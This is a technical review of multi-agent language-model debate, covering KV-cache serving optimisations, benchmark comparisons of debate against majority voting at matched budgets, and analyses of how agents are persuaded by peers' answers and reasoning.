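Online services usually process a language model request in two stages, according to *SparseX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. In the second, decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

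Prefill is much faster per token than writing because the GPU can process a prompt's tokens in parallel. *RebaseKV* (Qin, M S and colleagues, 2026) timed both stages for Qwen2.5-7B on one RTX A6000 GPU. Reading a prompt of roughly 800 tokens took 137 milliseconds, and writing took 24 milliseconds per token, so writing one token took about as long as reading 140.

At these speeds, an agent takes about 0.3 seconds to read a 200-token question and three 500-token answers, then 12 seconds to write 500 tokens of its own. Because reading is so much faster than writing, the debates of Ferreira and colleagues could process 3.4 times as many tokens as sampling in 1.6 times the time.

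Reading can take longer than writing when the question is long and the answer short. With 2,000 tokens of passages and a nine-token answer, as in the single-answer runs of Hu and colleagues, reading would take 0.34 seconds and writing 0.22. Zhang and colleagues describe prefill (reading the prompt) as the main source of delay in typical applications with long prompts. A debate about a long document is closer to this case than a debate about a word problem.

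Prefix caching, the technique behind the discounts on repeated input, avoids reprocessing part of a prompt by reusing stored keys and values up to the first token that differs from an earlier prompt. This gives the same result as recomputing them, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token, its position and the text before it.

Prefix caching fails on most peer messages because the text before them differs between agents' prompts. Suppose that agents B and C both read A's message in the second round. B's prompt contains the 200-token question, B's own 500-token answer and then A's message. C's prompt follows the same order but contains C's own 450-token answer instead of B's. A's message is identical in both prompts, but it starts after 700 tokens in B's and after 650 in C's.

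A server can correct the position fairly easily. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position, so the server can rotate a stored key to its new position. Correcting for the different text before the message is harder, because in the deeper layers the keys and values of A's message contain information from the text that originally preceded it, and rotation doesn't remove that.

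Limited memory also slows debates. When the cache is full, servers usually discard the entries that have gone unused for longest, which may belong to the agent that is about to speak. *KVFlow* (Pan, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the known order of agents to keep the prompts needed soonest and to load others back from ordinary computer memory in advance. It ran up to 1.83 times faster on single workflows with long prompts and up to 2.19 times faster with many workflows at once. The model's answers stay the same because the cached values are exact.

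KVFlow protects only the fixed part of each agent's prompt, such as its role description. It discards changing text first, including the messages agents receive from each other in a debate.

### TokenDance

In *TokenDance*, Bian, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a server for agents that all read the same messages after each round. Each agent's prompt consists of its private history followed by the last round's messages. An ordinary server treats these prompts as unrelated requests, so it processes and stores the same messages separately for each agent.

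This duplication causes delays by filling memory. Once the space for KV caches is full, the server has to pause requests and move data elsewhere. In one test with Qwen2.5-14B on a GPU with 80 gigabytes, ten groups of agents made 250 requests and filled 99.3 percent of that space. The same number of independent requests filled 59.2 percent, because each freed its memory on finishing, while the agents' caches had to stay in memory for the next round.

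TokenDance first makes the shared text recognisable. The program that assembles the prompts puts a special separator token between the private history and each message. The server then looks up each block by its content, wherever it appears in a prompt.

Next, the server adapts the stored keys and values to the new prompts. It rotates the keys to their new positions, computes fresh keys at one chosen layer and finds the tokens where fresh and stored keys differ most. It recomputes only those tokens and reuses the rest. CacheBlend, an earlier system, does the same for one request at a time. TokenDance handles a whole round in a single pass, so it doesn't repeat the rotation and comparison for each agent. Prompts must have the same length and meet other conditions to share a pass. The server processes the rest separately.

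After this step, the agents' caches are nearly identical, so storing all of them in full would waste memory. TokenDance keeps one complete cache, the master, and for every other agent stores only the blocks that differ from it. Each block holds 32 tokens, and an agent's cache typically has 500 to 700 blocks. In one simulated round, about 53 blocks per agent differed with Qwen2.5-7B and about 60 with Qwen2.5-14B. When an agent needs its cache again, the server loads the master and applies that agent's differences while transferring it to the GPU.

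If this reduces each additional cache by a factor of C, N agents need the space of

1 + (N − 1)/C

full caches. Bian and colleagues measured a C of 11.2 for the smaller model and 17.5 for the larger. Ten agents would then take up the space of 1.8 or 1.5 full caches instead of ten.

TokenDance reduced total delay by a factor of up to 2.3 compared with vLLM, a widely used server, running with prefix caching. It also supported up to 2.7 times as many agents at once within the same time limit. Bian and colleagues tested TokenDance on two social simulations rather than on debates. In these simulations, agents play out scenarios such as a Valentine's Day party, an election and a hurricane.

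Debates would probably gain less. The simulations limited each round to 1.5 seconds, which leaves room only for short messages, so reading takes a larger share of the time than it would with long solutions. The gain is also smaller with fewer agents. At one request per second, handling the round in one pass made prefill 2.57 times as fast as request-by-request reuse with ten agents, but only 1.31 times as fast with five and 1.17 times as fast with three, the most common size in the debate experiments described so far.

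### Reused caches and wrong answers

TokenDance produces the same output as the method it uses to adapt the caches, which is CacheBlend's by default. That output can differ from what the model would produce if it processed the whole prompt from scratch. With random sampling switched off, three of eight simulated scenarios ran identically to the end under TokenDance and vLLM. In the other five, at least one agent's output eventually differed. These simulations have no correct answers, so the differences don't show whether the output got worse.

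Reusing cached keys and values can reduce accuracy on mathematics problems. *KVCOMM* (2025) tested cache reuse on GSM8K with groups of two to five agents. With CacheBlend, accuracy fell from 82.0 percent with two agents to 57.1 percent with five. KVCOMM's method records how the keys and values of sample texts change from one context to another and uses these records to correct those of new texts. Its accuracy fell only from 81.5 to 79.6 percent, and it reused 70 to 87.6 percent of the cache.

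Reusing caches may be even riskier for a judge. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that methods which work for agents writing answers can change the decision of a judge comparing those answers. The judge must compare the answers with one another, but a cache computed separately for each answer doesn't include the connections between them.

*LatentRemedy* (2026) describes a case in which a reused cache led a model to the wrong choice. The model had to pick an argument for abolishing capital punishment that matched the key point "The death penalty is irreversible". The cache for the list of arguments came from an agent on the opposing side, whose key point was that the death penalty saves the state money. The model chose the right argument when it read everything afresh, but with the reused cache it chose one about people who cannot and will not change. It made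 the same mistake with EPIC, a method that repairs reused text at the boundaries between blocks.

### An earlier first token

RebaseKV, a system by Qin and colleagues, applies to agents that work one after another and have different role instructions at the start of their prompts. The next agent writes only the first few tokens of its answer using the previous agent's cache, with the keys rotated to match their new positions, while the same GPU computes the exact cache for the new prompt in the background. When the exact cache is ready, the model reprocesses those first tokens on it and continues from there.

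With five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B and solving GSM8K problems, the first token of each later agent appeared after 46 milliseconds instead of 135. Qwen3-8B needed 63 milliseconds instead of 159. An earlier test on a different GPU compared speed and accuracy for several methods:

| Method (Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K) | Time to first token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Read every prompt afresh | 79 ms | 90.6% |
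| Keep using the previous agent's cache | 26 ms | 75.4% |
| RebaseKV | 26 ms | 88.0% |
| KVCOMM | 105 ms | 83.1% |

KVCOMM was slower here than processing everything from scratch. Its accuracy figure has a standard error of 4.8 points. Reusing the old cache throughout also made agents ignore their roles. An agent assigned the role of programming expert wrote code in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent when it processed its prompt from scratch. RebaseKV brought the rate back up to 98 percent.

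RebaseKV's remaining loss of 2.6 points came mainly from the last agent, which was supposed to state the answer briefly. Working from the previous agent's cache, it began a step-by-step explanation in its first few tokens and continued in that style. Its median answer length rose from 7 to 240 tokens, and some answers hit the 400-token limit before reaching a result. When this agent processed its prompt from scratch, accuracy on 300 questions was 91.8 percent both with and without RebaseKV.

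The longer answers also added far more time than the early first tokens saved. At 24 milliseconds per token, 233 additional tokens take 5.6 seconds, while four early starts save less than 0.4 seconds. Qin and colleagues report a change of at most 1 percent in total time, but that figure excludes decoding time.

A debating agent needs its peers' complete messages before it can start, so it gains nothing from an early first token, although it helps a person who is watching the answer appear.

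### Delays that better serving cannot remove

In each round, an agent waits for a free GPU, reads the prompt and writes its answer. Better use of memory shortens the wait, and cache reuse shortens the reading. The savings may be small. In another test by Qin and colleagues, a run of five agents took 21.4 seconds in total. The agents waited a median of 79 milliseconds each for their first token, or about 0.4 seconds together. Even if reading took no time, the run would be less than 2 percent shorter.

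In the same test, the server processed the known part of each agent's prompt while the previous agent was still writing. This gives the same result as processing the whole prompt at once. It cut the wait for the first token to 63 milliseconds, but the total time stayed almost the same, at 21.6 seconds. In a debate, a server could use this method to process the faster agents' messages while the slowest agent is still writing.

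Faster hardware or a smaller model speeds up both debate and independent sampling, but a debate must still write its rounds one after another. If every answer took half as long, the debate's average time in the worked example would fall from 54.4 to 27.2 seconds, and sampling's from 28.4 to 14.2. To catch up with sampling, a debate needs fewer rounds or shorter answers in its later rounds.

A program could also cut off the slowest of the three agents in each round as soon as the other two finish. The debate in the example would then take 32.5 seconds on average, but each round would produce only two answers, and the missing one might be from the agent that had reasoned at greatest length.

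## Whether debate beats a vote at the same cost

A debate uses more tokens and time than a vote among the same number of independent answers, so it is worth using only if it is more accurate. Most experiments with copies of a single model have found no gain in accuracy. Most of the experiments that did find a gain used teams of different models or measured the budget differently.

### A vote on the first answers

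Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of collecting several answers from the benefit of discussing them. Five copies of one model answered each question and then debated it. The experimenters compared the vote after the debate with a vote on the five first answers. The seven benchmarks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and HH-RLHF (picking the more helpful or less harmful of two replies). Average accuracy was as follows:

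| Method | Answers per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate with two exchanges | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate with three exchanges | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate with five exchanges | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The debates produced three to six times as many answers as the vote and still scored lower on average. For Qwen, however, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote reached 99 percent and the two-exchange debate reached 76. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. Differences on single benchmarks mean little because the test sets are small. On formal logic, for example, Qwen's debate led by 1.6 points, or two questions out of 126.

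Debate and voting scored closer together with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the two-exchange debate differed by about 0.3 points on both GSM8K and HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents, one exchange changed accuracy by at most one point on each of four benchmarks, raising it on one, lowering it on two and leaving it unchanged on the fourth.

Earlier papers reported clear gains from debate over voting, but Choi and colleagues suspect that part of the gain came from how answers were extracted. When they extracted GSM8K answers with the rules that Du and colleagues had used, debate scored 75.3 percent and voting 67.0 percent. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0 percent. Extraction rules that miss correct answers in the first round can therefore make debate look useful.

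### Why expected belief stays the same

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model each agent as holding a weight for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent gives it. Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before drawing its answer. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

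Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer and S its total weight. If it reads n answers, of which c are right, its new belief is

p′ = (pS + c) / (S + n).

Now suppose that the agents it reads have the same average belief p. They give np right answers in expectation, so the expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The discussion can raise or lower an agent's belief, but on average the belief doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, as with a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

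Take an agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so its belief is 0.7. It reads three answers, each right with probability 0.7:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 7 and 6 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 8 and 5 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 9 and 4 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 10 and 3 | 0.769 |

The expected number of right answers is 2.1, so the expected belief is (7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7, as before.

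Voting does improve on a single agent. A majority of three independent agents with a belief of 0.7 is right 78.4 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1 percent. Choi and colleagues prove that if each agent is right with probability p above one half, the majority of N agents is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

The bound is loose for small groups (51 percent for the nine agents above), but it shows how quickly errors become rarer as independent votes are added. With more than two possible answers, a large enough group also succeeds when p is below one half, as long as the right answer is more likely than any wrong one.

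The theorem concerns an individual agent's belief, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. If three agents with weights of 7 and 3 all read the same three answers, they end up with the same new belief. A second vote is then right 78.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than the first, because their votes are no longer independent. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) argues more generally that debate may change the variance of the agents' beliefs and the correlation between them without raising expected correctness.

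### Where real agents depart from the model

The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition, but other arrangements may not. Suppose four agents in a ring each read their own answer and those of their two neighbours. All start with weights of 1 and 1, and only agent 1 answers correctly. Its belief and those of its neighbours fall to 0.4, while that of agent 3, on the opposite side, falls to 0.2. In the next round, agent 3 reads agents with an average belief of 0.33, so its belief should rise, while those of agents 2 and 4 should fall. The average belief across the ring still stays the same in expectation.

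A more serious simplification is that the model counts answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Real agents read whole solutions, and an agent that can spot a faulty step should give a wrong answer less weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique of this kind to the model, shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if the critique favours that answer, and trains models to produce such critiques. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for debates in which agents attach confidence scores to their messages, provided that confidence is correlated with being right. Neither condition is guaranteed, and an agent swayed by well-written mistakes would drift towards wrong answers.

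Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth could help debate by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five exchanges, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9 percent, six points above the vote on the first answers. This method requires knowing the right answer, so the result is only an upper limit. They also tried two rules that could work in practice. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the last majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their best averages were about 76.3 percent, slightly below the vote.

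The measured accuracies only partly fit the theorem. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. That holds on most benchmarks, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent over five rounds. The largest change apparently came before the first point on their curves. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4 percent of the arithmetic problems, but the debating agents started at 54.0 percent. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, which a neutral process can't explain. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may have contributed.

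A more direct test came closer to the prediction. Choi and colleagues gave agents formal logic questions, let each agent read only some of the others' answers, and ran the next round five times from the same state. For both Qwen and Llama, the average accuracy of the five runs stayed within 2.3 points of the previous round's.

### Nine answers each

A vote on the first answers shows whether the exchange added anything, but a user could also spend the later rounds' budget on more samples. The nine-sample votes of Ferreira and colleagues test that alternative against debates among three agents over three rounds. With the context-window errors corrected, the averages over their 23 models were:

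| Task | Single agent | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate improved on a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever there was room for improvement, and so did sampling. The only significant difference between the two was sampling's lead on CommonsenseQA, where nine samples did better than debate for 16 of the 23 models and worse for three. On MMLU, debate did better for 12 models and worse for seven, though its average was slightly lower than sampling's.

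With all three Qwen3.5 models, debate scored 4 to 7 points higher on GSM8K than a nine-sample vote. But the votes also scored 2 to 3 points below a single answer from the same model, which is unusual. Something other than the lack of discussion probably lowered the vote scores, or the drop was due to chance, since each score is based on 100 questions.

Debate did not beat sampling on the harder questions in MMLU-Pro either, where the same models averaged 60.8 percent with debate and 62.8 percent with nine samples. Ferreira and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with altered wording and numbers, to check whether the models had memorised the original questions. Debate scored 91.5 percent on this version and sampling scored 91.1 percent.

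The gap was widest for biographies, where 55.6 percent of the checkable claims were right after debate and 64.6 percent after sampling. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which pooled claims from nine sampled biographies but only three debated ones, so one bad draft affected the sampling score less.

Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with sampling in 980 combinations of model, task, context window and group size. Both methods had the same context window and number of votes, but the debating agents each revised their answer once. Sampling scored at least as high as debate in 93 percent of the settings. In a statistical test on the same questions, sampling was significantly better in 57 percent of settings and debate in 0.5 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. Revision itself raised the groups' accuracy by an estimated 0 to 6.7 points, which was rarely enough for debate to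 beat sampling.

That 93 percent depends on which settings they tested. Many of the windows were so small that peer messages crowded out the agents' own reasoning, and in 47 percent of the settings a single agent did at least as well as the debating group. With large windows, the two methods performed almost equally well, as Ferreira and colleagues also found.

Hu and colleagues found that debate did slightly better on average than a vote among three answers, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. But the debates cost 2.4 times as much.

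*PACE* (2026) re-examined three earlier comparisons and found that debate beat repeated sampling in only 17 to 21 percent of the contrasts. The oldest comparison, by Smit and colleagues (2024), did not report matching either tokens or costs, so later experiments with stated budgets have largely replaced it.

### What the exchange corrects

Debate does correct mistakes. In the transcripts of Ferreira and colleagues, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of agent-problem pairs, and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 percent. On balance the agents became more accurate, which departs from the neutral model.

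This net gain doesn't prove that the agents found errors in one another's reasoning. Suppose three agents, each right with probability 0.7, adopt the majority's answer. An agent then makes a corrective flip when it is wrong and the other two are right, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 14.7 percent. It makes a harmful flip with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3 percent. Corrective flips outnumber harmful ones by more than two to one, and each agent's accuracy rises from 70 to 78.4 percent. The group gains nothing, because a vote on the first answers was already right 78.4 percent of the time.

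Overturned majorities are better evidence of correction, since agents that just follow the majority can't produce them. Teams of one model overturned 42.9 percent of the wrong majorities from the first round, and mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent. These rates leave out the right majorities that the discussion overturned, but a separate test with ten mixed teams allows a rough estimate. The first-round vote was right 84.6 percent of the time, and the vote after three rounds was right 87.4 percent of the time, a gain of 2.8 points. If these teams also overturned 63.7 percent of their wrong majorities, they gained 9.8 points that way, so they must have lost about 7 points on questions that the first vote had got right, or roughly one in twelve of those questions.

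In the same test, nearly all of the improvement came with the first exchange, when accuracy rose from 84.6 percent to 87.2 percent in the second round. Accuracy then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent through the fifth round. The tokens used in those later rounds could have been used to generate more independent answers.

### One long chain of reasoning

A single agent can also use the whole budget to think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and several kinds of multi-agent system the same number of thinking tokens. Their questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, and require combining several facts. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

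The single agent was the best default, except at budgets so small that the models hardly reasoned. It matched or beat the multi-agent systems while using far fewer thinking tokens. Prompting it to think longer helped mostly with the Gemini models. For Qwen3, the standard single agent was usually stronger.

A single chain of reasoning keeps every intermediate result available, while each agent in a multi-agent system has to rebuild part of the argument from what the others wrote. This advantage depends on whether a model can use a long chain. The models Tran and Kiela tested can reason at length before answering. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.1 in its non-reasoning mode, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2 did not benefit steadily from additional chains of thought. None of the three scored above 51 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition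 problems, while a debate among them reached 68 percent.

### Experiments in which debate won

That debate used conditional progressive pruning, Ye and colleagues' method for selecting the messages each agent reads. Before each new round, a small trained network decides whether an agent should see its own last answer again, then decides whether to include each of the other agents' answers, one by one. Each decision takes into account the messages already selected. During training, the network received a reward if a selection led the agent from a wrong answer to a right one, and an equal penalty if it did the reverse.

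Ye and colleagues compared three-round debates with votes among samples. They measured cost relative to a full debate, adjusting for the different prices of the three models:

| Method | MATH, hardest level | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned debate | 68.2% (cost 99) | 68.7% (cost 98) | 66.3% (cost 99) |
| Full debate | 65.7% (cost 100) | 67.5% (cost 100) | 63.7% (cost 100) |
| Samples from all three models | 64.0% (cost 108) | 62.7% (cost 57) | 66.2% (cost 79) |
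| Samples from Grok only | 58.5% (cost 101) | 63.3% (cost 91) | 61.0% (cost 77) |

Pruned debate had the highest accuracy on all three tests, but the results are too weak to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that this ends the dispute over whether debate is valuable. On MMLU-Pro, debate beat sampling by only 0.2 points and cost more. On GPQA Diamond, it led by more than five points but again cost more. More samples would not have closed that gap if the experimenters reported each vote at its best size, as they may have done. However, each test had only 100 questions, so the gap amounts to about five questions.

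Debate's clearest win over a vote at a lower cost comes from a later run on the MATH problems, after Grok 4.3 had replaced the older version. Pruned debate scored 65.2 percent at a cost of 94, while a vote among 14 samples scored 62.5 percent at a cost of 95. When Ye and colleagues also cut off long answers in the first two rounds, debate fell to 63.0 percent at a cost of 84, compared with 62.0 percent at a cost of 68 for a vote among 12 samples. Debate without pruning scored 62.2 percent, between the two votes, but cost more than either.

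These teams combined three different models, so the results don't show that copies of one model would gain from debate. The pruning removed few messages. In the later run, the agents still read about 16 of 18 possible messages, so pruning hardly reduced the cost.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute the problem to the goals agents are given. An agent that has to defend an assigned side gains from misleading the judge, and one that seeks consensus may drop a useful objection. In the paper's collaborative version, each of the two debaters supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes valid points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checks their quotations against the source before a judge decides.

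They tested this mainly on error detection, where the agents must say whether another model's response contains a mistake. Their main measure, F2, combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flagged responses that did contain a mistake, and gives more weight to the first. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B together scored 83.5 with collaborative debate and 62.1 with competitive debate, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Voting among samples from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 requests. At the same number of tokens, collaborative debate also beat self-consistency with either model.

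The advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. When GPT-4o mini debated with the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o mini alone. On GSM8K, a debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.6 percent with 16 requests, while Qwen's self-consistency reached 90.8 percent. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, debate solved six of 30 problems with 16 requests and self-consistency solved four, but with four or eight requests debate solved one problem fewer than self-consistency.

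Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, judge multi-agent methods in general more favourably. Using equal computing budgets, they compared self-consistency and self-refinement, in which one agent revises its own work, with debate and mixture-of-agents, in which later agents build on the answers of earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the opposite ordering to each agent having its own context, so that peer messages did not use up a shared allowance for reasoning. Separate contexts can't be the whole explanation, because Ferreira and colleagues also gave each agent its own context and found only parity.

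### How budget, task and model decide the verdict

Nguyen and colleagues put the effect of the context window into a formula. Let G be the gain in accuracy that an agent with unlimited room gets from reading its peers. As before, p_max is its accuracy with unlimited room but no peer messages, and φ(g) is the share of its full accuracy that it reaches with g tokens. Debate can beat sampling with the same number of votes only if

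G × φ(g_debate) > p_max × (φ(g_sampling) − φ(g_debate)).

In the earlier example of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a 2,000-token window, five agents reach 99.3 percent of their full accuracy, so a gain of 0.6 points would be enough. With six agents, φ falls to 0.19 and the required gain exceeds 360 points, which is impossible. If reading takes no room in the window, any positive gain is enough. A larger window would not have helped Qwen, because reading a peer's answer lowered its accuracy on this task, but it could help Falcon3-7B, which gained from reading.

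The comparison also depends on how the budget is measured. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers. With the tokens their debates used, they could have drawn about 31 samples instead of nine, and in the same time about 14. The extra samples would help less than extra independent agents would, because copies of one model often make the same mistakes. At the error correlation of 0.36 from the same Qwen example, nine samples are equivalent to 2.3 independent agents and 31 samples to 2.6. Counting only output tokens can favour debate. On GPQA Diamond, the debates were nearly as accurate as the independent samples and used fewer output tokens.

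Strong models already solve most arithmetic and grade-school problems, so debate has little to correct. CommonsenseQA leaves more room for improvement, but an agent can't easily prove a peer wrong about an everyday assumption. Error detection suits debate better, since one agent can point to a specific flaw and another can check it. Some open-ended tasks, such as summarization, can't be decided by a vote. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B agents debate summaries of 30 news articles and used two measures of word overlap with reference summaries. After three rounds, the best agent's score rose from 27.6 to 28.3 on one measure and fell from 18.7 to 18.5 on the other, so debate added little.

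How much an agent can learn from its peers depends on the model. Debate helps only if the model makes mistakes to correct and can recognise a better argument when it reads one. If a model often produces a right answer but can't tell it from a wrong one, voting helps more than debate.

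## How one agent's error spreads to others

Voting leaves each agent's answer unchanged, but in a debate an agent can give up a right answer after reading a wrong one. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, report a case from the MATH competition problems in which one agent solved the problem but dropped its solution after reading another agent's wrong one. The debate ended on the wrong answer.

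### Counting lost answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among three agents using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small and by now old models. Each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice. The table shows how many percentage points the group's majority vote gained or lost through the discussion, averaged over five runs of 100 questions, for half of the ten groups they tested:

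| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| 1 of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and in seven on MMLU, but in only four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, including all three for GPT-4o mini.

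Wynn and colleagues also found that most agents that started with a wrong answer stayed wrong, and that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. But in the 23 mostly newer models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, switches from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse.

Such counts depend partly on how many agents start with the right answer, so they don't show how easily an agent is misled.

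Harmful flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, were most common when no other agent shared the right answer, and became rarer as more agents agreed with it. Social pressure could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of the questions. An agent whose answer no one shares is often facing a hard question, and might have changed its answer without reading the others. Separating the two explanations requires a reflection control, in which agents reconsider their answers without seeing anyone else's.

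Wynn and colleagues then tried to make agents put correctness ahead of agreement. Their prompt promised each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and told it to maximise its total. They took the idea from survey research, where paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. The prompt didn't reduce harmful flips, and in many cases it increased them. An incentive can help with a survey respondent who knows the right answer but chooses not to give it, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell which solution is right.

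In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether a student's solution was correct, given the reference answer. When the copies disagreed at first, the others' wrong arguments persuaded the correct agent in 35 to 40 percent of cases. The debate scored 87.0 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for a single agent. The overall loss is small, probably because the copies usually agreed from the start and because some agents switched from a wrong answer to the correct one.

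### Answers that change before the reasoning starts

Batra and colleagues looked for the moment at which an agent changes its mind. They collected responses in which an agent had switched to a new answer, cut off its written reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. In the most extreme version, the agent had read the other agents' messages but had not written a word of its own. The researchers then checked whether the option it rated most likely was the one it had eventually chosen in the full run. They did the same for agents that changed their answers in the reflection control:

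| Model | Change readable in advance, debate | Change readable in advance, reflection | Average difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column includes only questions on which agents changed their answers in both the debate and reflection conditions, so it isn't distorted by agents changing their answers on different questions in each. The experiment leaves out questions with numerical answers because the method needs a fixed set of options.

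Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler of the same length shifted the result by only 2.5 points. Reasoning the model had written for a different question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 to 4.6 points. Even irrelevant reasoning can therefore displace the early choice. In an ordinary debate, though, the agent's own reasoning usually leads to the answer that was already ahead.

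An agent that chooses early may still have evaluated its peer's solution, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes and may compare the solutions as it does so. The figures also combine harmful and corrective flips with changes on questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, so they measure influence rather than damage.

### What gives a message its weight

To find out which part of a message persuades, Batra and colleagues measured how strongly a reader leans towards a peer's answer Y over its own previous answer X:

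m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

They compared m, the logarithm of the odds of Y against X, when the agent saw no peer message, only the peers' final answers, or only their reasoning with the final-answer line removed. With Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the answers raised m by 0.59, multiplying the odds by 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning raised m by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7.

Suppose that X and Y are the only options and the reader initially gives Y a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. Seeing only the peer's answer raises the odds of Y to 0.45 (31 percent), and seeing only its reasoning raises them to 0.93 (48 percent). For Qwen, the two effects roughly add up in m, so the complete message raises the probability of Y to about 63 percent and the reader switches to Y.

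Reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the combined effect in Qwen and 60 percent in Gemma. On questions about values, its share was 66 to 70 percent in all three models. The experiment may overstate the importance of the argument itself, because a solution without its last line often still reveals the answer.

The effects didn't add up as neatly in the other models. In Llama, the complete message had a stronger effect than the sum of its two parts' separate effects, and in Gemma it had a weaker one. Sending only final answers would therefore reduce the effect of a wrong message, but it would also remove the steps where a reader could find the mistake.

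Readers also gave more weight to text labelled as their own. A debate prompt labels one solution as the agent's previous answer and the others as coming from peers. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels and left the text unchanged, m moved towards the solution now labelled as the reader's own by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving a solution to another place in the prompt changed m by at most 0.03.

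This preference makes a correct agent less likely to adopt a peer's mistake, but also makes a mistaken agent less likely to accept a peer's correction.

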